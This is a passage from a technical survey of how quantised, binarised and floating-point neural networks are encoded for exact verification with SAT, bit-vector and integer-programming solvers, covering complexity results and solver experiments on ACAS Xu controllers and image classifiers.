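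The weights of a trained network are known, so the encoding can omit the copies for their zero bits. The number 6 is 110 in binary, so 6x is 4x + 2x and needs one addition. An 8-bit weight has a sign and about seven bits of magnitude, half of which are 1 on average, so a typical product takes two or three additions. By this estimate, a neuron with 50 inputs needs about 175 additions, including those that combine the products. With 20-bit adders, this takes about 49,000 clauses, compared with 5,000 for a binarised neuron with the same number of inputs. An 8-bit version of one ACAS Xu network would need about 13 million clauses before any simplification.

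### Simplifying the formula

Henzinger and colleagues reduced this burden by simplifying the balanced encoding in three ways. Two of the simplifications use interval analysis, a simple form of bound propagation. Interval analysis suits quantised networks because clipping keeps each neuron between 0 and its limit, so the intervals cannot keep growing from layer to layer.

The first simplification removes cases of the clipping function that can never occur. Suppose a neuron's output is clipped to the range from 0 to 63. If its value before clipping always lies between −40 and −3, the output is always 0. If the value always lies between 5 and 50, clipping does nothing and the encoder can leave it out. If the value always lies between −10 and 50, the encoder needs only the comparison with 0. The published rule for leaving out the clipping swaps the two bounds. As written, it would also leave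 out the clipping for the range from −10 to 50 and let negative outputs through.

The second simplification gives each bit-vector the smallest width that can hold every value in its interval. In a 6-bit network, the general formula reserves 23 bits for a sum of 784 products. If the analysis shows that the sum stays between −300 and 500, 10 bits are enough.

The third reuses products. Each neuron sends its value, x, to many neurons in the next layer, so the formula multiplies x by many weights. Six-bit weights have only 64 possible values, so with 64 outgoing connections some weights are almost certainly equal, and the encoder can compute the product for those weights once. It also reuses a product if the new weight is an earlier weight negated or multiplied by a power of two. For example, once it has 3x, it gets 6x by shifting 3x one place to the left.

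Henzinger and colleagues tested the result on a 6-bit digit classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. For each image, they checked whether changing every pixel by one to four brightness steps could change the classifier's answer.

| Encoding | SAT solver inside Boolector | Queries solved, out of 391 | Median time for solved queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Lingeling | 63 | 8,803 seconds |
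| Balanced | CaDiCaL | 115 | 2,798 seconds |
| Balanced, with the three simplifications | CaDiCaL | 318 | 5 seconds |

They report a speed-up of over three orders of magnitude, but this includes the effect of changing the SAT solver. With CaDiCaL used for both encodings, the median runtime fell by a factor of about 560. This comparison is rough because each median covers only the queries that the method solved. The older encoding solved fewer queries, and probably easier ones, so the figure may understate the gain.

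Almost all of the gain came from removing clipping cases. Without this step, the solver finished 88 queries, fewer than with the plain encoding. It finished 315 without minimal widths and 316 without the reuse of products. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that the latter two steps create extra links between variables, which hinder Boolector's initial search.

*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) replaces multiplications with shifts and additions. Its networks serve as proofs that digital circuits meet their specifications, not as controllers, and an SMT solver checks each proof. The encoder writes each weight as a sum of powers of two, so 6x becomes (x << 1) + (x << 2). This makes the simplification for known weights explicit before the formula is passed to the solver.

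The encoder also sums the products with positive weights and those with negative weights separately, using the absolute values of the negative weights, and then subtracts the second sum from the first. Negative numbers had slowed the solver considerably. One likely reason is that bit-vector solvers store −3 in eight bits as 11111101, which has seven 1s, while 3 has only two. *Neural Model Checking* reports that the separation made solving faster, but gives no figure and does not measure the effect of the shifts. The networks were tiny, mostly with hidden layers of eight and five neurons, so the benefit for a controller with hundreds of neurons is uncertain.

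### Rounding and clipping as linear constraints

Multiplying by a known weight is easy in an integer program because the weight is a coefficient in a linear equation. Integer programs have no shift operation, so dropping the last bits of a sum takes extra work, whereas in SAT it takes none.

Mistry and colleagues express the shift with two inequalities. Let s be the sum and z a whole-number variable for the shifted result. With a constant c that is at least 1 − 1/2^F and less than 1, the constraints are

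s/2^F − c ≤ z ≤ s/2^F

In the example neuron, s = 6 and F = 2. With c = 0.75, z must lie between 0.75 and 1.5, so it can only be 1. For s = 7 the range is 1 to 1.75, so z is again 1. For s = 8 the range is 1.25 to 2, so z is 2.

If c were 1, s = 8 would permit both 1 and 2, and the solver could choose the wrong one. If c were 0.5, s = 7 would give the range 1.25 to 1.75, which contains no whole number. The program would then have no solution for a possible input, and the verifier could report a proof even though a counterexample exists.

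Clipping works like the ReLU in the mixed-integer program described earlier, with a 0-or-1 variable d and a large constant M. To limit a value t to at most U, the encoder writes:

y ≤ t, y ≤ U, y ≥ t − M·d, y ≥ U − M·(1 − d)

Here d = 1 means that the limit applies. A similar set of constraints handles the lower limit.

This clipping also represents hardware that replaces an overflowing result with the largest or smallest value. Mistry and colleagues do not cover hardware that wraps round on overflow. Wrapping would be hard to express with linear constraints, whereas bit-vectors wrap round by default. The clipping limits have to match the device exactly. Mistry and colleagues' general formula gives −128 to 127 for 8-bit numbers, but their worked examples clip at −256 and 255, the range of 9-bit numbers.

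The program also includes the conversion of the inputs to fixed point. In one of their examples, an input ranges from 2.09375 to 3 and the format has four fraction bits. Multiplying the lower bound by 16 gives 33.5, which is rounded down to 33, so the integer input runs from 33 to 48 and the lowest input enters the network as 2.0625. The required property, an output of at least 2.09375, holds for the floating-point version but fails for the fixed-point one.

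Using more bits changes only the bounds of the variables, not the size of the program. Mistry and colleagues found that solving times stayed fairly stable between 4 and 16 bits. An 8-bit ACAS Xu network becomes a program with 15,480 variables.

### The PyTorch and TensorFlow scheme

The encodings so far assume that the step between neighbouring values is a power of two. PyTorch and TensorFlow, the most widely used software for training neural networks, allow any step. They represent a real number r by the integer

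q = round(r/s + z)

where the scale s is the size of one step and the zero point z is the integer that stands for 0. For values between −1 and 3 in eight bits, for example, s is 4/255 and z is 64. A ReLU on these integers replaces everything below 64 with 64.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, present the first encoding, by their account, that captures this scheme precisely. After a layer has added its products, it multiplies the sum by a factor that combines the scales of the weights, inputs and outputs. It then rounds to the nearest integer and clips. If v is the value before rounding and y the whole number after it, the constraints are

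y − v ≤ 0.5 and v − y ≤ 0.5 − ε

The small constant ε makes the second inequality strict, so a tie has only one solution. Because the sum is a whole number, v can take only certain values, and the encoder can choose ε small enough not to exclude any of them.

These constraints round every tie upward, so 2.5 becomes 3, whereas PyTorch's rounding function rounds ties to the nearest even number, giving 2. The combined factor can also cause errors. It is rarely a power of two, so a device has to store an approximation, either in floating point or as an integer followed by a shift. If the encoder uses a slightly different value, a result close to a tie may round the other way. Ties are rare with arbitrary scales, but an encoding has to handle them correctly to be bit-exact.

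To keep the program small, Huang and colleagues substitute the formula for v into the inequalities, which leaves only whole-number variables. In their experience, such programs are easier to solve than those that also have continuous variables. They also merge the ReLU with the clipping, as the deployed software does. In the example above, clipping to the range 0 to 255 and then applying the ReLU is the same as clipping to the range 64 to 255. QVIP, an earlier integer-programming tool by Zhang and colleagues (2022), supports only a simpler quantisation scheme. Huang and colleagues note that it uses piecewise constraints, which treat different ranges of a value separately and add many redundant variables.

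Interval analysis shrinks the program further. Huang and colleagues extended an existing analysis for ReLU networks to handle rounding, which widens each interval by at most half a step at either end, and clipping, which they write as two ReLUs. If a neuron's interval lies entirely on one side of a clipping limit, the encoder can fix the 0-or-1 variable for that limit in advance. Sometimes the intervals alone prove the property, so the solver is not needed. On one small convolutional network, the analysis cut the number of queries that timed out from 94 in 100 to none, but it helped much less when the input ranges were wide.

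For wide ranges, a direct search for counterexamples works better. The search follows the slope of the network's output, but the slope of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore round the values as usual but compute the slopes as if there were no rounding. If the search finds a counterexample, they don't need to run the integer-programming solver.

### Rounding errors inside the solver

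Mistry and colleagues prove that their rounding constraints are correct, but the proof does not cover the solver's arithmetic. Both their team and Huang's used Gurobi, a commercial solver that calculates in double-precision floating point. This weakens the claim to exactness, even though the network contains only integers.

The problem arises partly because the solver accepts values that are almost whole numbers. Mistry and colleagues set this tolerance to 10^−9, so a 0-or-1 variable that should be 0 may be 10^−9. If M is a billion, multiplying it by that variable gives 1, and a neuron's value could be off by a whole step. Tight bounds from interval analysis also help here, because they allow a much smaller M.

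The rounding constraints have a similar weakness. For networks with B-bit numbers, Mistry and colleagues recommend setting c to 1 − 2^(−2B). When s/2^F is exactly 2, the lower limit for z is then 1 + 2^(−2B), which is meant to exclude 1. This limit exceeds 1 by about 0.000015 for 8-bit numbers, but only by about 2 × 10^−10 for 16-bit numbers, which is smaller than the solver's tolerance, so the solver could accept 1 as the result. Their tests included 16-bit networks. Choosing c separately for each shift, halfway between its smallest permitted value and 1, fixes the problem. With eight fraction bits, this leaves a margin of 1/512.

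A tolerance mostly admits values that the exact constraints would exclude, so it typically produces false counterexamples, which an engineer can detect by running the integer network on them. A false proof is harder to detect. The solver discards parts of the search after solving versions of the problem in which integer variables can take fractional values. A rounding error at that stage could discard a real counterexample, and the solver provides no checkable proof when it reports that no solution exists.

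This is still a smaller gap than the one for Reluplex, where the real-number model also differs from the network that runs. Some integer-programming solvers avoid it by calculating with exact fractions, but they are slower. The user can also confirm the result with a bit-vector solver, which adds no rounding errors. Its SAT solver can produce a checkable proof that the clauses are unsatisfiable, although the user still has to trust the bit-blasting that produced them.

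## How hard verification is in theory for each kind of arithmetic

Formulas that encode a network exactly get larger from Boolean to integer to floating-point arithmetic, but their size is only a rough guide to how hard verification is. Complexity theory compares the verification problems rather than their encodings, and classifies them by the time or memory an algorithm needs in the worst case as the input grows. Here the input is the full description of the network and the property.

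### The complexity classes

A problem is in P if some algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps never exceeds a fixed power of the input's length. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. SAT is in NP because a satisfying assignment can be checked quickly, clause by clause. PSPACE contains the problems that can be solved with polynomial memory, however long that takes. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the certificate may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

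Each class contains the one before it. Most computer scientists believe that P is smaller than NP, but nobody has proved this, or that NP is smaller than PSPACE. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* says that many regard the conjecture that P ≠ NP as the most fundamental in the field.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. PSPACE-hard and PSPACE-complete are defined the same way, with PSPACE in place of NP.

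If P ≠ NP, no algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, but individual cases may still be quick to solve. SAT is NP-complete, yet *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Hecher, Fichte and colleagues, 2023) describes it as an essential tool for solving a wide variety of problems efficiently. *Exploiting the SAT Revolution for Automated Software Verification* (Cordeiro) notes that solvers can now check formulas with millions of variables. Complexity classes also ignore constant factors, so two problems can share a class even if one always takes a thousand times longer to solve.

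### ReLU networks over the rational numbers

In the real-number model, the verification query for ReLU networks with rational weights is NP-complete. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) shows that it is in NP by using a list of which neurons are on as the certificate. Once the list fixes every neuron, the network computes a linear function, and the input range, the forbidden outputs and the on-off state of each neuron can be written as linear inequalities. Linear programming can then determine in polynomial time whether some input satisfies them all.

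Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the certificate. Sälzer and Lange point out that this argument is incomplete because a counterexample might have too many digits to write down in polynomial time. Their own proof avoids this problem because every solvable linear program with rational coefficients has a solution of polynomial length.

The proof also shows that the difficulty comes from determining whether each ReLU is on or off. A network with k ReLUs needs at most 2^k linear programs, so the problem is in P if k is bounded by a constant. With no ReLUs, one linear program is enough, as *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) also notes.

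To show that the query is NP-hard, Sälzer and Lange translate 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three literals per clause, into a network made of small parts called gadgets:

| Gadget | Formula | Output |
|---|---|---|
| NOT | 1 − x | 0 for x = 1, and 1 for x = 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3) | For inputs of 0 or 1: 1 if at least one input is 1, otherwise 0 |
| AND | The sum of all the clause values | Equal to the number of clauses if every clause is true |
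| Test for 0 or 1 | ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ | 0 if x is 0 or 1, and not 0 for any other x |

The last gadget, the test gadget, is necessary because the network accepts fractions. For example, a formula can have four clauses with two literals each: a OR b, a OR NOT b, NOT a OR b, and NOT a OR NOT b. Every assignment of 0s and 1s makes exactly one clause false, so the OR gadgets' outputs sum to 3. With a = b = 0.5, however, every OR gadget outputs 1 and the sum is 4, as if the formula were satisfiable. The test gadget outputs −0.5 for this input, and the query excludes it by requiring every test gadget to output 0.

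Katz and colleagues used a different test, ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), where ε is a small number. They took an output between 0 and ε to mean that x was close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange show that every x between 0 and 1 gives such an output. Their own gadget repairs the proof, so the theorem still holds.

### Restrictions that do not make the problem easy

The problem remains NP-hard for much simpler networks. Sälzer and Lange prove this for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive). It is still NP-hard with only two values, −c and c, if the property can use arbitrary linear inequalities, so binary weights alone do not make verification easy. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification is hard even when the property is only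 that a single output, such as a steering command, never exceeds a limit, rather than a *Reluplex*-style property with several outputs.

Verification can be hard even for very narrow networks. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, prove that it is NP-complete for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per layer. Their proof encodes a whole truth assignment in the input's base-4 digits, with 1 for true and 3 for false, and the layers read it digit by digit. The problem is in P for networks with one neuron per layer, and its complexity remains open for widths of two and three.

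In the worst case, verification time depends heavily on the network's depth and number of inputs. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions on which it is linear, and a verifier can check them one at a time. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of regions as at most proportional to n^(h·d), where n is the number of neurons per hidden layer, h the number of hidden layers and d the number of inputs. It also proves that no algorithm can be fundamentally faster than this enumeration on every network, assuming that 3-SAT requires exponential time.

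For an ACAS Xu network, with n = 50, h = 6 and d = 5, the formula gives 50^30, or about 10^51, regions. No verifier could check that many, but Reluplex proved property φ3 with tens of thousands of case splits.

One possible explanation for this difference is that networks that are hard to verify depend on precisely tuned weights, which training would rarely produce. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) tests a version of this idea mathematically by adding a small random error to every weight. It proves that, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no exact verifier is fast on average over these errors for every starting network. The proof uses formulas in which every assignment either violates at least a tenth of the clauses or can be improved until it violates none. The gap between safe and unsafe outputs then grows with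 the formula, so small errors almost never close it. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

### Why quantised networks looked harder

Henzinger and colleagues proved in 2020 that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard when the property is a bit-vector formula. Such a formula can refer to individual bits, for example by requiring that the third and fifth bits of an output are never both 1.

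The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true, which is PSPACE-complete. These formulas contain "for every" and "there is". The formula "for every x there is a y such that exactly one of x and y is true" is true, because y can be the opposite of x. Changing the order to "there is a y such that for every x exactly one of them is true" makes it false, because y must then be chosen before x.

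Henzinger and colleagues encode all the cases in a single wide number. One "for every" variable gives two cases, so each number has two bits. The variable x becomes the constant 01, false in the first case and true in the second. The variable y becomes an input of the network. In the first formula, y may depend on x, so it can be 10. Bitwise XOR then gives 11, so the condition holds in both cases. In the second formula, y cannot depend on x, so the network forces its two bits to be equal. With y = 00 or y = 11, the result is 01 or 10, so the condition fails in one of the two cases.

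With k "for every" variables, the numbers need 2^k bits. The network builds the constants by repeatedly copying and shifting blocks of bits, which takes at most 2k + 4 neurons per variable. The proof works because the input gives the bit-width in binary, which is short even for enormous widths. For example, writing the width 2^40 takes 41 binary digits, but a single number of that width takes up 137 gigabytes.

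Since the real-number problem is only NP-complete, Henzinger and colleagues took their theorem as the first theoretical evidence that quantised networks are harder to verify. They thought this partly explained why tools for quantised networks lagged behind those for the real-number model. They also noted that bit-vector formulas can express more than typical properties require, and that they had proved only a lower bound. The upper bound is NEXPTIME.

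### The 2026 classification

Alsmann and colleagues argue that many readers misunderstood this result. They distinguish two cases. In the first, the network is already quantised, so each stored weight takes up the number of bits set by the format. In the second, the input is a network with rational weights and a separate number format, whose bit-width is written in binary. This corresponds to importing a trained network and specifying the precision at which to run it.

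| Network and arithmetic | Linear properties | Bit-vector properties |
|---|---|---|
| Rational weights, exact arithmetic | NP-complete | Not classified |
| Already quantised, fixed or floating point | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Rational weights, separate fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational weights, separate floating-point format with constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
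| Rational weights, separate floating-point format with any exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

Verifying an already quantised network is in NP because a counterexample serves as the certificate. Its numbers are no longer than the stored weights, and checking it only requires running the network once and evaluating the property. The 3-SAT reduction shows that the problem is also NP-hard, because its gadgets use only 0, ½ and 1, which every non-trivial format represents exactly. The AND gadget's sum grows with the number of clauses, so Alsmann and colleagues assume enough bits to hold it. A chain of two-input ANDs, each computing ReLU(a + b − 1), would avoid large sums and keep the problem NP-hard even at a constant eight bits.

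The complexity therefore rises to PSPACE only when the property is a bit-vector property and the bit-width is stated separately. In their introduction, Alsmann and colleagues attribute the rise to bit-vector properties alone, but their table shows that these properties do not raise the complexity for a network that is already quantised.

The NP result for linear properties with a separate format is less certain. Its proof assumes that rounding the weights takes polynomial time, but a weight of 1/3 rounded to 2^k bits is exponentially long. This doubt does not affect networks whose weights are already stored in their final format.

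### Why floating point leaves a gap

Alsmann and colleagues use a finite automaton to show that the fixed-point problem is in PSPACE. A finite automaton is a machine that reads symbols one at a time and moves between a finite number of states. Theirs reads one bit of every input and output at each step, starting with the lowest bits, and checks the network's arithmetic by passing carries from each bit to the next, as the adders in bit-blasting do.

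The automaton's state contains the bit position, the carries, a remainder for checking the rounding, and a guess about which neurons are on. The carries stay small however wide the numbers are, and a position up to 2^k takes about k bits to store. Each state therefore has a short description, although there are exponentially many states. A second automaton checks the bit-vector property in the same way. Deciding whether any input is accepted by both automata takes polynomial memory, because the search never has to write out all the states.

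This bit-by-bit method does not work for floating-point addition, because the processor first has to line up the two significands. To add 1,024 and 1, for example, it shifts the significand of 1 by ten places. Bits that have to be added together are ten places apart in the stored numbers, so the automaton has to keep track of the bits in between. If the exponents can be arbitrarily wide, the shift can be exponentially long, and so can the description of a state.

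If the exponent width is constant, so is the longest possible shift, and the automaton can store the bits it needs. Alsmann and colleagues give the example of the bfloat16 and 32-bit formats, which differ in precision but both have eight exponent bits. One proof method fails for unlimited exponent widths, but Alsmann and colleagues leave open whether the problem is in PSPACE or harder. This question has little bearing on deployed controllers, whose exponent width is fixed.

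### Comparing the formats at fixed precision

At fixed precision, verification is NP-complete for Boolean networks, as it is for integer and floating-point ReLU networks. The problem is in NP because a counterexample is a list of bits, which is easy to check by running the network. It is NP-hard for logic-gate networks because they can encode any SAT formula directly. A binarised neuron can compute a three-literal clause by counting, since three inputs of −1 or +1 add up to at least −1 unless all three are −1. If the network also receives the negation of every input, the inputs that a neuron should ignore cancel against their negations.

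Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantised networks are feasible "without any asymptotic overhead" compared with real-number solvers. This claim is stronger than the theorems support. NP-complete problems can be translated into one another in polynomial time, but the translation can make a problem considerably larger, and the best algorithms for the two versions may differ greatly in speed.

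The type of network can matter more than the number format. In *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025) prove that verification is PSPACE-complete for quantised networks that process graphs, even with fixed-width numbers. The activation function matters too. Bournez and colleagues note that some curved activation functions make the real-number problem at least as hard as solving systems of polynomial equations over the real numbers, which researchers believe lies outside NP. With finite precision, the problem stays in NP as long as the device can compute the function in polynomial time, because one can still check a counterexample by running the network on it.

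Finite precision also changes the result for controllers with few inputs. The one-input networks of Bournez and colleagues need two binary digits for each Boolean variable, so a 32-bit floating-point input, with its 24 significant bits, can encode only about 12 variables. If both the number of inputs and their bit-width are fixed, a verifier can run the network on every possible input in time polynomial in the size of the network.

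This puts 8-bit and 32-bit controllers in the same class, but their constant factors differ greatly. Five 8-bit inputs have 2^40 combinations, about 1.1 trillion, and checking them all at ten million evaluations per second would take about 30 hours. Five 32-bit inputs have 2^160 combinations, far too many to enumerate. Any advantage of low precision lies in differences like this one, which complexity classes don't capture and only practical tests can measure.

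## What solver experiments show about network size and running time

Verification is in the same complexity class for binary, integer and floating-point networks, so only experiments can show whether they differ in practice. In these experiments, the number of neurons affects running time less than how researchers trained the network and how much of the input the property leaves free.

Most of the tests use image classifiers, not controllers. They usually check robustness, which means that no change to an image within a stated limit alters the network's answer. Researchers summarise the results as verified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a solver proves robustness.

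### Binarised image classifiers

For a few years after Narodytska and colleagues published their SAT encoding in 2018, binarised networks were harder to verify in practice than real-valued ones. Jia and Rinard report that, as late as 2020, solvers were too slow to measure a binarised network's robustness meaningfully. On a digit classifier with 1,100 hidden neurons, their solver, MiniSatCS, was over a hundred times faster than the SAT solver they had extended.

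They then verified convolutional networks of two sizes. For digit images, the layer dimensions give about 4,800 binary neurons in the small network and 48,000 in the large one. For comparison, they quote published results from Xiao and other researchers, who used mixed-integer programs to verify real-valued ReLU networks of the same layout. Both methods had 120 seconds of solving time per image. The table shows average times per image, including the time to build the formula. Brightness ranges from 0 to 1.

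| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Binarised: time | Binarised: verified accuracy | Real-valued: time | Real-valued: verified accuracy | Real-valued: timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | Small | 0.016 s | 89.3% | 5.5 s | 94.3% | 0.05% |
| Digits, 0.1 | Large | 0.11 s | 91.7% | 157 s | 95.6% | 0 |
| Digits, 0.3 | Small | 0.015 s | 66.4% | 7.1 s | 80.7% | 1.0% |
| Digits, 0.3 | Large | 0.12 s | 77.6% | 204 s | 59.6% | 24.1% |
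| Colour photographs, 2/255 | Small | 0.027 s | 26.1% | 66 s | 45.9% | 1.9% |
| Colour photographs, 2/255 | Large | 0.18 s | 30.5% | 366 s | 41.4% | 9.6% |
| Colour photographs, 8/255 | Small | 0.033 s | 18.9% | 61 s | 20.3% | 2.5% |
| Colour photographs, 8/255 | Large | 0.18 s | 22.6% | 422 s | 19.8% | 5.4% |

The binarised networks were 338 to 2,441 times faster to verify, and none of their queries timed out. Their verification time grew roughly in line with size, as a network with ten times as many neurons took about seven times as long.

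Part of the gap comes from building the formulas. For the large real-valued digit network with changes of up to 0.1, building the program took almost all of the 157 seconds, and solving it took 0.27 seconds. The mixed-integer encoding needs bounds for the hidden neurons, which the tool must recompute for every image. The SAT encoding requires only one pass through the weights, and a verifier can reuse it for other images. In this test, the binarised network was about 1,400 times faster overall but about 110 times faster in solving time alone. For the small photograph networks, however, the gap was larger in solving time alone than overall.

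The coarse rounding of the digit images also helped, because a black pixel still rounds to black after brightening by 0.3. The background, which fills most of each image, therefore cannot change, and the solver only has to check changes to pixels in and around the digit. In the query for the real-valued network, every pixel can vary.

The binarised networks were faster to verify but less accurate. They had the higher verified accuracy in only two of the eight comparisons, and timeouts on the real-valued networks could explain both. On digits with changes of up to 0.3, the large real-valued network would have the higher verified accuracy if about three-quarters of its timed-out images were robust. On photographs with changes of up to 8/255, about half would be enough. The binarised networks also made more mistakes on unaltered images. In the 2/255 test, they classified about 47% of the unaltered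 photographs correctly, compared with 61% for the real-valued networks.

The results also show that testing can miss many counterexamples. Jia and Rinard attacked each network with a standard search that follows the slope of its output towards a wrong answer. The small binarised digit network withstood changes of up to 0.3 on 80.7% of the images, but the solver proved it robust on only 66.4%. No query timed out, so the attack must have missed an existing counterexample for about one image in seven. The small real-valued network had a similar gap.

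An exact encoding also makes it easy to state unusual properties. Jia and Rinard combined the small and large digit networks into a system that rejects an image if the two disagree. The solver searched for an image that both networks misclassify in the same way, which took 0.003 seconds on average. It found one in 17.2% of cases, compared with 22.4% for the large network alone. An engineer could use the same kind of query to check a controller that has a second network as a safeguard.

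### Training matters more than size

Jia and Rinard's training methods affected running time far more than network size did. Spreading the zero weights evenly across the layers of the small digit network, instead of concentrating them in one, cut MiniSatCS's average time per image from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds, with almost no change in accuracy.

In the large digit network, the penalty that lowers the neurons' thresholds cut the average solving time from 41 minutes to 0.005 seconds. The true speedup is probably larger, because some queries on the version without the penalty reached the one-hour limit. Both versions have the same 48,000 neurons, so the number of neurons is a poor predictor of whether a solver will finish. A solver may be unable to verify a binarised network trained only for accuracy.

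Xiao et al. also trained their real-valued networks to be easy to verify, so the comparison is fair in this respect.

### Logic-gate networks and global properties

Kresse and colleagues tested much smaller networks on a harder kind of property. Their logic-gate classifiers had three layers of 50 to 300 gates each. The largest had 900 gates, fewer than a circuit for three 8-bit multiplications. They trained the classifiers on five sets of personal records, such as credit applications and census data.

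One of the properties, fairness, required that two people who differ only in gender or ethnicity receive the same answer whenever the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. Because the property must hold for every possible person, the formula contains two copies of the network and leaves almost all the input bits free. Kresse and colleagues repeated the query with different thresholds to find, to within 0.05, the lowest one at which the property holds. They set a time limit of eight hours.

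Of the five datasets, only German Credit caused timeouts. For its networks with more than 100 gates per layer, no verification run finished for ethnicity, and only one did for gender. German Credit is the smallest dataset, with 1,000 records, but it has the most features, 16 after preprocessing. One solver may therefore fail to finish within eight hours on a network of 450 gates, although another needs a tenth of a second for 48,000 binary neurons. The main reason is probably the property being checked, since a robustness query covers only inputs close to one image. A controller property such as φ3 lies between these extremes, because it covers a range of situations but only one run of the network.

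On census data, adding gates to the last layer also greatly increased the solving time, while adding them to earlier layers increased it only slightly. This is probably because the encoding has to sort and compare all the output bits to compute the confidence. Checking only whether one command exceeds a limit would avoid most of that work.

A property can also hold only because no input meets its condition. When Kresse and colleagues tested robustness to larger changes in the census data, the lowest safe threshold was sometimes higher than the confidence of any input, so the property applied to nobody. They checked for this by using the solver to search for an input that reaches the threshold. The same check makes sense for controllers. If a property begins "whenever the intruder is close and the previous advisory was a strong left turn", someone should confirm that such situations occur.

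Kresse and colleagues did not directly compare their networks with floating-point ones. In the closest earlier work, Athavale and colleagues reported that most queries took less than a minute, but some took several minutes when Kresse and colleagues tried to reproduce them. Kresse and colleagues also cite Biswas and Rajan's work on floating-point networks of similar accuracy, where every query either produced a counterexample or timed out. This suggests that logic-gate networks are easier to verify, but the two groups used different encodings and properties.

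### Integer networks

Experiments on integer networks have used smaller networks than experiments on binarised ones. The digit classifier of Henzinger and colleagues had only 96 hidden neurons, yet almost a fifth of the queries went unsolved. The interval analysis of Huang and colleagues helps mainly when the input ranges are narrow, but controller properties usually cover wide ranges.

These results fit the circuit sizes estimated earlier, which put an 8-bit neuron at about ten times as many clauses as a binarised one. They do not isolate the effect of the extra bits, because the binarised networks had also been trained in a way designed to help the solver, and the 96-neuron classifier had not.

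### Proofs that another program can check

All these results depend on the solver being free of bugs. Running the network easily confirms a counterexample, but a claim that none exists is harder to confirm. For such claims, CryptoMiniSat-BNN (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) writes proofs that a separate program can check.

The experiment used 960 robustness queries about binarised networks of various sizes, in which a limited number of input bits could flip. In 125 of these queries no counterexample exists, and the solver has to prove this. Each tool had 500 seconds.

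| Solver | How it represents a neuron | Queries solved, out of 125 | Proofs checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL | Ordinary clauses | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat | Linear inequalities over 0-or-1 variables | 123 | 67 |
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN | One counting constraint | 125 | 124 |

RoundingSat solved nearly every query, but its checker got through only slightly more than half of the proofs within the time limit.

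Checking proofs raised CryptoMiniSat-BNN's average time per query from 16 to 60 seconds, with each failure counted as twice the time limit. In a separate test without proofs, CryptoMiniSat-BNN and MiniSatCS both solved all 960 queries. CryptoMiniSat-BNN took at most 75 seconds per query, and MiniSatCS took at most 309. An engineer can therefore have checkable proofs for these networks without using a slower solver. The proof covers only the formula, so the engineer still has to trust the program that translated the network and the property into it.

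### Counting the violations

In the other 835 queries, a counterexample exists. Yang and colleagues argue that this is to be expected of trained networks, so a yes-or-no answer may reveal little. Counting the violating inputs distinguishes a controller that violates a property on a handful of inputs from one that violates it on half of them.

Each satisfying assignment of the exact encoding corresponds to one run of the network, so counting the assignments gives the number of inputs that violate the property. A network with real-valued inputs has infinitely many possible inputs, so a tool would have to measure the volume of the violating set instead.

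Listing the assignments is usually too slow. Approximate counters add random XOR constraints, each of which requires an odd or an even number of randomly chosen variables to be true. Each constraint rules out about half of the assignments. The counter adds constraints until few enough assignments remain to list, then doubles the number remaining once for each constraint. If 37 assignments remain after ten constraints, the estimate is 37 × 2^10 = 37,888.

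Yang and colleagues set their counter to estimate the true number to within a factor of 1.8, with a probability of at least 80%. For a true count of 10,000, that means an estimate between about 5,600 and 18,000, which is precise enough to tell a rare fault from a common one.

With a limit of 5,000 seconds, their tools produced a checked count for 827 of the 960 queries. An earlier counter that used ordinary clauses finished 663 counts, but a checker confirmed only 41 of them. Its certificates are very large because they must record the value of every auxiliary variable in every listed assignment. Exact counting was harder, and the exact counter Ganak finished 424 queries, without certificates.

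A count of violating inputs gives every input the same weight. A controller that violates a property on one input in a million still poses a high risk if the aircraft often encounters that input.

### A direct comparison on ACAS Xu

In *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) trained binarised and ordinary versions of an ACAS Xu controller network. They compared them by checking part of property φ10, which requires "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away, and fixed the speeds of both aircraft to simplify the query.

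| Network | Inputs | Loss (lower is better) | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binarised | Full precision | 2,174 | 2.37 s | Violated |
| Binarised | 8-bit | 1,634 | 5.73 s | Holds |
| Ordinary | Full precision | 1,203 | 41.44 s | Holds |

Lazarus and Kochenderfer conclude that binarised controllers are about 20 times faster to verify. That figure comes from comparing the ordinary network with the binarised one that violates the property. A solver can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, but to prove that the property holds, it has to rule out a violation for every input. Comparing the two networks that satisfy the property gives a speedup of about 7 times.

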